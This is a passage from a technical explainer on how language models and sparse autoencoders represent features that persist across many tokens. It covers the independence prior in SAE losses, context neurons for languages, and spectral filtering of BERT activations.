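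Persistent interference could also mislead someone looking for persistent features. If several errors add up to more than the threshold, the affected feature appears to be on, possibly for hundreds of tokens. A long run of activity therefore does not prove that the model is representing the corresponding property.

A reader with memory could remove much of this error. The French feature's reading is strong throughout the passage, so the reader can average it over a few dozen tokens to get a good estimate of the feature's strength, then subtract a tenth of that estimate from the other feature's reading. Subtracting the recent average of the other feature's reading would be cruder, because it would remove constant signals along with constant errors. This cruder method would help to detect commas in a French passage but would hide a second persistent feature.

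### What many tokens with the same active features reveal

If the same features are active at many tokens, the vectors at those tokens are repeated measurements of one unknown set of features. This should make the set easier to identify, and results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show how much easier.

Let Φ be a known matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The vector at one token is y = Φx, where x has at most k nonzero entries. The spark of Φ is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. In m dimensions, the spark is at most m + 1. A single y is guaranteed to determine x uniquely if and only if k is less than spark(Φ)/2.

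For several tokens, the vectors form the columns of a matrix Y = ΦX. Each row of X holds one feature's strength over time, and only k rows are nonzero. Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, proved that Y is guaranteed to identify X if and only if

k < (spark(Φ) − 1 + rank(X))/2

Chen and Huo had already shown that this condition is sufficient. The rank of X is the number of linearly independent patterns of strength among its rows. With 100 dimensions and the largest possible spark, the guarantee covers up to 50 active features when the rank is 1, 54 when it is 10, and 99 when the active features' patterns are all linearly independent.

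Extra tokens therefore help only when feature strengths vary. If every active feature has a constant strength, all the columns of X are identical, so its rank is 1 and five hundred tokens identify no more features than one token does. If ten features vary independently and ten others are constant, the rank is at most 11, because the constant features all share the same flat pattern and together add at most 1. A feature that tracks the probability that a text is French should soon level off, which makes it nearly constant for most of a passage.

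Davies and Eldar describe a recovery method for the best case, where the rank equals k and the observed vectors span the same space as the active directions. The method checks each direction in the dictionary and keeps those that lie within this space. But if "French", "legal dispute" and "formal style" all stay at constant strengths, the vectors contain only a fixed weighted sum of the three directions. The individual directions need not lie in the observed space, so the method can miss all three.

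The practical benefit is also smaller than the guarantees imply. For almost all dictionaries, k + 1 dimensions are enough for one vector to identify almost all sets of k active features, though finding the set may require an impractically long search. Several standard algorithms for shared sets, including those that penalise the total strength of each row, gain nothing from rank in the worst case. The theorem also assumes no noise and known directions, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions.

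When measurements are noisy, repeating them helps estimate a constant feature, because errors from short-lived features average out. This gives a more accurate estimate of the combined contribution of "French", "legal dispute" and "formal style", but doesn't separate them. They can be separated only if their strengths vary differently within the passage, or if they appear in different combinations in other passages, such as a French recipe or an English contract.

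## What a token-by-token sparse autoencoder assumes about time

The usual kind of SAE learns feature directions and detects them without comparing neighbouring tokens. Its training loss is a sum with one term per token. Lubana and colleagues argue that using such a loss means treating language as if each token's features were drawn independently of those at other tokens. The derivation takes only a few lines, but it is harder to settle how much follows from it.

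### From a sum to a prior

For a text of T tokens, let xₜ be the activation vector at token t, zₜ the list of latent strengths there, and D the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

Σₜ (‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ))

where the encoder computes zₜ from xₜ alone. The first term is the reconstruction error. R(zₜ) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths.

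Lubana and colleagues interpret this loss as Bayesian inference, following work on sparse coding by the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to P(activations | codes) × P(codes). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian noise, the squared error corresponds to the first factor. The penalty then corresponds to the second factor, the prior, which describes how probable the codes are before anyone looks at the activations:

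P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

*Priors in Time* shows in Proposition 4.1 that if a joint probability is the product of identical factors, one per token, it describes independent draws from a single distribution.

Suppose a latent is either on or off, with a density of 1%. An independent prior gives it a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, of being on at four given tokens, whether they are adjacent or far apart. For four adjacent tokens, the two-state chain with a mean run of 500 tokens gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.998³, or about 1%, which is a million times higher. The independent prior also gives a text that alternates between French and Python at every token the same probability as one that switches once halfway through.

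The proposition covers four common kinds of SAE, which enforce sparsity in different ways.

| Kind of SAE | Sparsity rule | Active latents at each token, according to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A penalty on the latents' total strength | Same distribution at every position |
| JumpReLU | A penalty on the number of active latents, each with its own learned threshold | Same distribution at every position |
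| TopK | Keep the K strongest latents at each token | Exactly K |
| BatchTopK | Keep the nK strongest activations in a batch of n tokens | Same distribution at every position, with an average of K |

### The same budget at every position

The last column of the table shows Corollary 4.1.1. If the codes are independent draws from one distribution, the numbers of active latents are too, so the expected number is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

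Suppose a model's vectors contain 10 features near the start of a text and 50 after a few hundred tokens, when there is more context to track. A TopK SAE with K = 30 would then activate 20 latents too many at the start and leave out 20 features later. Lubana and colleagues think real SAEs have this problem, because the dimensionality of the activations they studied grew with position.

That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because the measure of dimensionality compares the vectors at one position across many different texts. If 100 equally common features had directions at right angles, and each text contained exactly one of them, the measure would give 100, although one latent would be enough for any single vector. Growing dimensionality could therefore mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on, while the number of features at each token stays the same.

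Only TopK fixes the number of active latents at each token. With the other rules, the prior describes what to expect before the activation is seen, and the actual number can be higher or lower. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The lowest counts were mostly at the special token that marks the beginning of a text, so the number of active latents in that SAE did depend on position, at least at the first token.

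### When nearby vectors get different latents

Proposition 4.2 assumes that the activations lie on a smooth surface whose dimension near some point is m, meaning the activation can vary in m independent directions there. If an SAE reconstructs the activations accurately using K latents at a time, and K is smaller than m, then some points near this one must have different sets of active latents.

A fixed set of K latents can only produce vectors in a K-dimensional space, which is too small to cover an m-dimensional surface, so the SAE has to switch latents to follow the surface.

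For example, suppose the activations vary in two dimensions, so m = 2, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. It could cover the plane with latents at angles of 5°, 15°, 25°, and so on. Each vector would activate the latent closest to it in angle, with a squared error of less than 1% of its squared length. A vector at 39° would activate the latent at 35°, and one at 41° would activate the latent at 45°, so two almost identical vectors would have codes with no active latents in common. With K = 2, the SAE could use the same two latents, at 0° and 90°, to represent every vector between them exactly.

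If the vectors for a passage drift slowly across such a boundary, one latent turns off and another turns on, even though nothing important about the passage has changed. A persistent property can then look like several short-lived ones. Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature among several latents, as in the base64 example.

The proposition needs two corrections. The preprint's main text states it for K ≤ m, but the proof covers only K < m, and it is false in general for K = m. Vectors that differ only in length form a one-dimensional set, and a single latent can represent them all. The proof also requires the error to be practically zero. In the example, vectors at 36° and 38° both activate the latent at 35°, with a small error and no switch, so how often switching happens depends on how much error the SAE tolerates. The version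 published at ICLR 2026 keeps Proposition 4.1 and the corollary but omits Proposition 4.2 from its theory section and appendix of proofs.

### The cost of repeating a feature

In a 2024 online discussion, a critic made the more practical argument that per-token SAEs are inefficient. Properties that people find meaningful often belong to a whole phrase or passage, but a per-token SAE must represent them again at every token.

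Suppose an SAE uses 20 latents per token on a 256-token passage, which gives it 5,120 slots. If five features, such as "French" and "legal dispute", are on throughout the passage, they take up 1,280 slots, a quarter of the total. A code that recorded only changes would need about five entries for them, one for each feature when it turns on, leaving about 1,275 slots for details that are new at each token.

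The Bayesian account gives a similar result. An efficient code describes an event in a number of bits equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of its prior probability. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, encoding a run of 256 active tokens takes about 1,700 bits under the independent prior but 7.4 bits under the two-state chain, 6.6 of them for the first token.

Recording only changes also has disadvantages. The decoder needs access to earlier entries to rebuild the French component of every vector, and one missed switch could make the reconstruction wrong for the rest of the passage. The code also has to record any changes in the feature's strength from token to token. The critic also worried that an SAE with access to earlier tokens might perform complicated calculations that could be as hard to interpret as the language model.

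### Spurious localization

The same critic predicted that a latent representing a property of a whole passage would turn on and off within the passage for no apparent reason, and called this spurious localization. This would happen because activating the latent reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty at only some tokens.

The L1 penalty shows how this works. Let s be the strength of the French direction in a token's vector, and assume that this direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other active direction. The best strength a for the French latent minimises (s − a)² + λa. The solution is a = s − λ/2 when s is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. If λ is 1, five consecutive French tokens might give:

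| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French in the vector (s) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| French latent (a) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The model represents French at all five tokens, but the latent has three separate runs of one token each.

In a TopK SAE, the French latent can switch on and off even if s is constant, because the SAE keeps only the K most active latents at each token. With K = 20, the French latent might rank fifth at a comma and be kept, then rank 21st at a rare surname and be dropped.

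The one-token lapses that Cagnetta and Acevedo found fit this prediction, but they could have other causes. The model may represent a property only at the tokens where it is useful. The lapses could also come from feature absorption, in which a more specific latent replaces a general one on some tokens. For example, the direction of a latent for the French word "les" might include the French direction. The SAE could then leave the general French latent off at "les" and use one fewer active latent.

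Checking whether the French component of the vector also disappears during a gap would help tell these causes apart. If it does, the gap is in the model's own representation. If the component remains, the gap comes from the SAE, and a specific latent that is active in the gap, like the one for "les", would point to absorption.

### Ordinary training practice

None of the usual ways of training an SAE gives it information about neighbouring tokens, though some reduce the problems described above.

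Researchers usually collect activations from many texts and shuffle them before training. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of up to 128 tokens and batches of 4,096 tokens. Without shuffling, each batch would hold 32 full sequences. If 1% of sequences were in French, about 72% of batches would contain no French, and the rest would contain at least 128 French tokens. With thorough shuffling, a typical batch would contain about 41 French tokens, give or take 6.

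Shuffling doesn't change the total loss, because the loss is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. But it removes the information about which tokens were neighbours, so training a temporal dictionary requires keeping at least some neighbouring tokens together. Shuffling also makes successive training vectors close to independent, so the independence assumption is roughly true of the shuffled data, though not of the text.

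BatchTopK shares a budget of active latents across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Luo and colleagues used it for every SAE they trained. Bussmann and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of active latents. They did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret.

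The shared budget makes each token's activations depend slightly on the other tokens in the batch. With K = 32, a batch of 4,096 tokens shares 131,072 activations. If one token has ten more than average, the others have about 0.002 fewer each, on average. The proof of Proposition 4.1 treats the batch as one complete text, but in a shuffled batch the tokens sharing the budget come from unrelated texts.

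After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation kept in each. The code for one input then no longer depends on the others in its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, divides its dictionary into nested groups. For example, the first 2,000 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and so must the first 8,000 and the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

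This discourages absorption. If the general French latent is in the first group and the latent for "les" is not, leaving the French latent off at "les" makes the first reconstruction worse. A nested dictionary should remove one cause of flickering, but its loss is still a sum over tokens, so it doesn't directly reward keeping a latent on from one token to the next.

Bricken and colleagues subtract a fixed, learned bias vector from every activation before encoding it and add it back afterwards. The bias represents what all texts have in common without using any latents, but it does almost nothing for rare persistent features. Suppose a French feature has a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. A bias equal to the average activation removes only 0.1 from the French component, leaving 9.9 on French tokens for the latents to represent. A separate bias for each document could absorb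 much more, but the SAE would have to estimate it from other tokens in that document.

### How much harm a false prior does

Minimising a sum doesn't require its terms to be independent. As in the toy model, persistence alone doesn't change which per-token dictionary is best, even with a sparsity penalty on each token's term.

The prior is also unrealistic in ways unrelated to time. Lubana and colleagues derive a Laplace distribution over each latent's strength from the L1 penalty. This distribution gives a strength of exactly zero a probability of zero, so a random draw from the prior would have every latent active at every token. SAEs trained with this penalty nevertheless produce sparse codes. A penalty can therefore be useful without plausibly describing the data, and the same may be true of the assumption of independence over time.

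An independent prior does not force the codes to be independent. Lubana and colleagues derive the prior from the loss and leave out the encoder, which computes each code from an activation. If neighbouring activations are similar, their codes usually will be too. For example, Luo and colleagues measured persistence in SAE latents that lasted for hundreds of tokens.

A false prior does the most harm when the evidence is weak. Suppose the previous token was in French. An independent prior still puts the chance that the current token is French at 1%, while the two-state chain puts it at 99.8%. Below, the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the current vector is in French text than in other text.

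| Evidence in the current vector | Probability of French, independent prior | Probability of French, two-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times more likely | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 times more likely | 5% | 99.96% |

A prior that treats tokens as independent leads to the same conclusion as one that accounts for the surrounding text when the vector clearly represents French, but when the evidence is faint, it leads to the conclusion that French is absent, even in the middle of a French passage. SAEs don't calculate these probabilities, but their thresholds have a similar effect. If the false assumption of independence causes flickering, lapses should be concentrated at tokens where the feature is weak, and they should become more common as the sparsity budget shrinks.

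In an abstract for NeurIPS 2025, Lubana and colleagues reported that SAEs recovered concepts and reconstructed activations less well later in a text, and they attributed this to a mismatch between the prior and the data. But later activations might also be harder to encode. A cleaner test would keep the encoder, the data and L0 the same and change only how the loss treats neighbouring tokens.

Lubana and colleagues keep part of the independence assumption in their own method. It separates what earlier tokens predict from what is new, and assumes the new part is independent from token to token. They acknowledge that this assumption may also be false.

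### What the model can read at one position

Another defence of per-token codes is based on the transformer's architecture. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the vector at each position separately. If an MLP uses the fact that the text is French, that fact must be present in the vector it receives. Bricken and colleagues chose an encoder that resembles an MLP layer partly for this reason, because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself can't access.

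The critic who made the cost argument replied that this leaves out attention. Before the last attention layer, a vector can be ambiguous on its own, because a later attention layer can still use information from other positions to resolve the ambiguity. The same vector might have different meanings in two different texts.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't rule out per-token codes. Attention computes what it takes from each position using that position's vector alone, so a per-token dictionary can describe the information available there. The dictionary can't describe information that exists only in the relationship between positions.

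In the court article, the model might store "French" in the vector at every token from 401 to 600. A per-token SAE could then find it at each token, and a temporal dictionary would mainly save slots and reduce flickering. Alternatively, the model might store "the language is now French" near token 401 and only "no change of language" at token 450, and use attention to connect the two. No per-token dictionary could then find "French" at token 450, however well trained.

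This kind of ambiguity has to be resolved by the last attention layer, since after that the model can't read from other positions. Per-token codes should therefore work best in late layers. Lubana and colleagues found that the part predicted from earlier tokens dominated in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, but no longer did when they trained their method about 81% of the way through the model. They suggested that the assumptions behind standard SAEs might be right for deeper layers but not for earlier ones.

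## Single neurons and latents that stay on through a passage

Researchers found single units that track a property through a passage years before they trained SAEs on language models. Early examples came from recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. One memory cell turned on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Others tracked code comments or the depth of indentation.

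An LSTM updates each memory cell by

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

where f, the forget gate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value remains, and i·g is what the network adds at this step. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its value whatever the next character is. The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. To keep 90% of its value over 230 characters without any additions, it would need a forget gate of about 0.9995.

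Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a larger LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the text was positive or negative. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units. When the researchers held it at +1 or −1, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match, though the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. The unit follows the sentiment of the current part of a review, so its value can change before the review ends. Its corpus density in a collection of reviews is also too high for a persistent feature.

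### How a transformer rebuilds a feature at every token

A transformer has no equivalent of cₜ₋₁, the cell state an LSTM carries over from the previous token. Each layer computes a token's vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and earlier ones. If a neuron in layer 6 detects French at token 450, the first layer that can use that result at token 451 is layer 7. Passing the result from each token to the next uses one layer per token, so a 12-layer model would run out of layers after about a dozen tokens. A feature that stays on for 200 tokens needs either attention that reaches far back or new evidence at nearly every token.

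Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how attention can do this in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. A layer's attention consists of several heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. Some first-layer heads spread their weight over a wide window. The weight falls slowly with distance and depends only weakly on which tokens are there. For token i, it is approximately

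pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

where p depends on the token's position and c on its identity. The sum in the denominator runs over hundreds of tokens, so chance differences between them largely cancel, and it stays fairly steady through a text. If it is treated as a constant, each earlier token makes a fixed contribution to a given neuron, scaled by its position. The combined input from six such heads is then roughly

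Σᵢ pᵢ × contribution(xᵢ)

which is a weighted word count. For one neuron, "favour", "colour" and "London" make positive contributions, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" make negative ones. The total shows whether the surrounding text is in Commonwealth or American English. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in this way from the model's weights and one sample text, which was needed only to estimate the denominators. The neurons did not have to be active on that text.

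This averaging explains how a neuron can stay on without a memory. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same past, so they get almost the same average. If a head's weights fall by 1% with each token of distance, moving forward one token replaces only 1% of the average. The weights also add up to 1, so a long British passage gives no stronger signal than a shorter one with the same mix of words. The neuron's input therefore levels off, as a variable that tracks a probability should, instead of climbing steadily like the log-odds.

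The drawback is a slow response. With the same weights, when a text switches from English to French, it takes 69 French tokens to outweigh the English ones. The best possible predictor would detect the switch within a few tokens. GPT-2 Small also has first-layer heads that focus on nearby tokens, and the current token provides evidence too, so the model has faster ways to detect the switch.

Gibson's account is an approximation for one layer of a small model. The search for neurons assumes that the current token is "the" and is halfway through the context window. The approximation is less reliable for code, because some heads give more weight to very common words such as "the", and code contains an unusual number of these words. In deeper layers, the vectors that attention averages already contain information about their surroundings, so those layers may detect context differently.

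### Context neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for neurons that respond to the kind of text the model is reading. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. They used seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The texts came from the European Parliament for human languages, GitHub for programming languages, and the models' training data for document types.

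The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, then trained probes to predict the text's label from a limited number of neurons, in some cases only one. A neuron that responds only to French nouns can also have a high average in French text, so they recorded the selected neurons' activations at every token. They found neurons that are active almost only in French, in code written in Go, or in US patents. For example, many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go.

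To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them (fixed their activations at zero) and measured the change in the models' prediction loss. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest, the increase was 0.2%. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, so it may spread the same information more widely, or it may compensate for the missing neuron in other ways.

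Ablation hardly changed the loss on other kinds of text. The neuron is already near zero in English text, so fixing it at zero makes little difference there. The result mostly just confirms that the neuron is selective.

Many of the code neurons turn off inside comments, and the French neuron turns on in other languages at French names and words associated with France. A comment might interrupt the Python neuron halfway through the program, and a French judge's name might activate the French neuron for a token or two in the court article's English introduction. These exceptions shorten runs and lower within-document density, but they aren't necessarily errors. Comments are usually in ordinary language, so a "Python" neuron that ignores them may represent something narrower, such as text that follows Python's syntax.

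Gurnee and colleagues had reason to expect that persistent features would get their own neurons. Phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" can't end at the same token, so a model can store them in overlapping sets of neurons and never need to read both at once. A feature for French text is active alongside thousands of other features over the course of a passage, and any interference with them would recur throughout. The model must also judge whether a text is French from many small pieces of evidence. It may store the result as a matter of degree, which makes interference harder to remove with a threshold.

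Their findings fit this idea. In early layers, individual neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, and the model could identify a phrase only by combining several neurons. Neurons that seemed dedicated to one context appeared mainly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they could not prove that a neuron has only one meaning, since a random sample of text can easily miss a rare second meaning.

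### What the German neuron is for

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, traced how one context neuron affects the rest of the network. The neuron distinguishes German from English and is in the fourth of six layers in the smallest Pythia model. When they replaced its activation with its average on English text, so that later layers received the signal they would normally get in English, the loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

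Part of this effect is direct, because the neuron's output raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest passes through later neurons that respond to the start of a common German sequence and predict its continuation, but only if the German neuron is on. For example, a later neuron might predict the last token of a trigram (a three-token sequence) from the first two in German text, but not in other text. Removing the German signal more than doubled the loss on 189 trigrams. Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams because they depended on the neuron, so the figure doesn't describe German trigrams in general.

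To check the trigrams, Quirke and colleagues placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. Such a list has no grammar or topic, so if it turns the neuron on, the neuron must rely at least partly on individual words, as in Gibson's weighted word count. They did not trace how earlier layers compute the German signal, so the two studies cover different halves of the process in different models.

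Early in training, the model learned to detect German and to complete the trigrams at about the same time, but its trigram predictions did not yet depend on the neuron. Removing the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at the 20th saved checkpoint, compared with over 10% at the 100th. The trigram predictions gradually came to depend on the neuron, yet they barely improved.

Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference. A neuron that detects a German trigram may also respond weakly to unrelated text, and requiring the German signal would suppress those responses. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which each neuron in a group represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A persistent signal for the type of text would then indicate which meaning applies. Persistent features could therefore make superposition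 work better for short-lived features. The toy model can't show this benefit because it has no context. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in the German circuit.

### Programming languages that share their neurons

Some persistent properties have no dedicated neurons. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared English with 11 programming languages. They measured the share of tokens in each language on which each neuron was active, then selected neurons whose activity was concentrated in one or two languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron also had to be active on more than about 55% of the tokens in at least one language.

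This is close to a threshold on within-document density, but it doesn't guarantee long runs. If a neuron had a 55% chance of being active on each token, independent of the others, its active runs would average just over two tokens.

Kargaran and colleagues turned off the selected neurons for one language at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually harmed predictions in that language more than in the others. For Java and C#, the difference was small, however many neurons they turned off. The model's internal representations of these two languages also closely matched those of several other programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B, a model specialised for code, the method worked well only for English.

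For human languages, by contrast, Kargaran and colleagues cite earlier work that easily found neurons specific to languages such as French. In that work, turning off "English" neurons also harmed other languages. A property can therefore last for a whole document without having a unit specific to it. A Java file looks much like a C# file at most tokens, so the model may represent it mainly through features that the two languages share.

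The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three of the model's 32 layers, where the network prepares its output. So some of them may raise the probability of a language's keywords where a keyword could come next, instead of tracking the language throughout the file.

### Latents that change their meaning between texts

SAEs can find persistent features that no single neuron represents, such as those for Arabic, DNA and base64 in "Towards Monosemanticity". Later work searched more systematically for language-specific latents, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* requires a latent to be active on only 10% of tokens. A latent that barely qualifies may respond only to a few common words of the language.

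The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B stay on over long stretches, but their meaning seems to depend on the text. They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so one latent in a pair is usually off when the other is on. In one text, for example, a latent was active on a passage about children's mental health, while its partner was active on mentions of a podcast.

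Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot whose contents change from text to text. They tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's vectors while it writes:

1. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair was active for five or more tokens in a row.
2. They let the model continue the text normally.
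3. They removed the pair's contribution to the vector, added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength, and had the model write another continuation. They repeated this for the other latent.
4. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether the answer was unclear.

For several pairs in the middle layers, more than three-quarters of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction (steering towards the "podcast" latent, for example, was meant to make the model write more about the podcast). The researchers then repeated the judgement with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 pairs that did best in the steering test, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

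The rise is less convincing than the steering result, because a continuation of a text about a podcast will resemble phrases from that text more than phrases from unrelated texts, whatever the latent represents. The original judgement avoids this problem because both sets of phrases come from the same text and only the steering direction differs.

Sun and colleagues are cautious about the register idea. They could not rule out that each direction has one constant meaning that is too abstract to describe easily, such as "the main subject" as opposed to "background". The latents might also be mixtures of several true features, since the SAE training objective does little to separate features that are active on many of the same tokens. All of their categories together explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

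If the register idea is right, both of the usual ways of finding persistent features have problems. Someone who reads a single document could label the latent "podcast", but the label would fail in the next document. A probe trained to detect podcasts across many documents would miss the latent. Only the direction's role in the passage would persist, and its content would have to be worked out from the text.

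### How common such units are

None of these examples shows what share of a model's units are persistent. Probing starts with a labeled property, such as being French text or Go code, and finds the neurons that match it best. It can't find properties nobody thought to label, and it can miss useful neurons that duplicate one already selected.

High accuracy can be misleading too, because researchers usually train probes on balanced data. Quirke and colleagues used equal amounts of German and English, and their neuron reached an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of German tokens the neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a neuron with this score is active on 97% of German tokens and 3% of all others. The table compares its performance on a balanced test and on a corpus that is 1% German.

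| | German tokens | Other tokens | Active on German | Active on others | Share of activity that is German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 97% |
| 1% German corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 | 9,700 | 29,700 | 25% |

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and most of the rest was on section headings.

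The number of neurons counted as German also depends on whether they must affect the model's predictions or only distinguish German from English. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, about 2% of the model's total, that distinguished the two languages with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most did so only briefly, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

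Newer work looks at neurons in general instead of searching for chosen properties. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire study that sorted each neuron's activity by the context it occurs in and the reason for it. Most neurons had only one such combination.

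If this holds widely, researchers could study persistent features in a model's own neurons and depend less on how an SAE divides those features. But a neuron with one clear function can still be active for only one token at a time, like one that responds only to "the" in mathematical prose. To estimate how many units are persistent, researchers need to measure how many tokens in a row each unit stays active on ordinary text, either for all units or for a random sample.

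## Measuring how long activity lasts along a sequence

A neuron's activations at successive tokens form a series of numbers, much like the samples in a sound recording. Standard signal processing methods can separate the slow changes in such a series from the fast ones. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) applied these methods to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words.

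### Slow and fast parts of a signal

Any series of N numbers is a weighted sum of N cosine waves. The discrete cosine transform finds the weights. The weight of wave k is

fₖ = Σₙ xₙ cos(πk(n + ½)/N)

where n runs from 0 to N − 1. Wave 0 is flat, so its weight depends only on the average of the series. Wave k goes through k/2 cycles over the text, so each cycle takes 2N/k tokens. A filter sets some of the weights to zero and adds up the remaining waves. Keeping only the lowest waves smooths the series, while keeping only the highest leaves mainly the differences between neighbouring tokens.

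Tamkin and colleagues applied five such filters to each of BERT's 768 output neurons. They then trained a linear classifier on each filtered version to label every token with its part of speech, the topic of its document, or the function of the utterance it belonged to, such as an apology. The fastest waves worked best for part of speech, the slowest for topic, and the middle band for utterances. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, repeated the first two tests on slightly different data, with these accuracies:

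| Waves kept | Tokens per cycle in a 512-token text | Part of speech | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 95.8% | 41.3% |
| 0–1 | 1,024 or more | 21.9% | 71.2% |
| 2–8 | 128–512 | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| 9–33 | 31–114 | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| 34–129 | 8–30 | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| 130–511 | 2–8 | 90.6% | 5.6% |

The cycle lengths in the table follow from the formula. Tamkin and colleagues list lengths about a quarter of these, because they give wave 8 a cycle of 32 tokens. Wave 8 completes four cycles in 512 tokens, so its correct cycle length is 128 tokens. The middle band, which they associate with sentences, is therefore closer to the scale of paragraphs.

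The documents came from 20 newsgroups, so guessing would give a topic accuracy of about 5%. The three fastest bands therefore contain almost no topic information that a linear classifier can use. The slowest band keeps only 2 of the 512 weights for each neuron, but its topic accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than that of the unfiltered activations.

This doesn't show that any neuron is steadily active. With only waves 0 and 1, every token's filtered vector is close to the average over the whole text, so the classifier has evidence from hundreds of tokens instead of one. Scattered activity can raise these values as much as steady activity can, as with the averages Gurnee and colleagues used. The topic task also favours slow filters because every token in a document has the same correct label.

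Müller-Eberstein and colleagues replaced the fixed bands with a weight between 0 and 1 for each wave, trained together with the classifier. For topic, the trained filter kept almost only the slowest waves and reached 72.1%. For part of speech, which depends partly on the surrounding words, it combined fast waves with some slower ones and reached 95.9%, five points more than the fastest band alone.

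They then trained filters for seven tasks in six languages, including Japanese and Chinese. Filtering hardly helped when each word had its own label, but it helped a lot when one label covered the whole text. For example, average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 44% to 56%. The filters for different languages overlapped by 94–98%, so the relevant timescales seem to depend much more on the kind of information than on the language.

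BERT can also learn to keep slowly changing information in particular neurons. Tamkin and colleagues trained it further with a different filter on each fifth of its output neurons, so that some could change only slowly and others only quickly. Topic accuracy rose from 32% to 51%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. The slowest fifth alone reached 45% on topic but only 17% on part of speech.

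### How long a unit remembers its context

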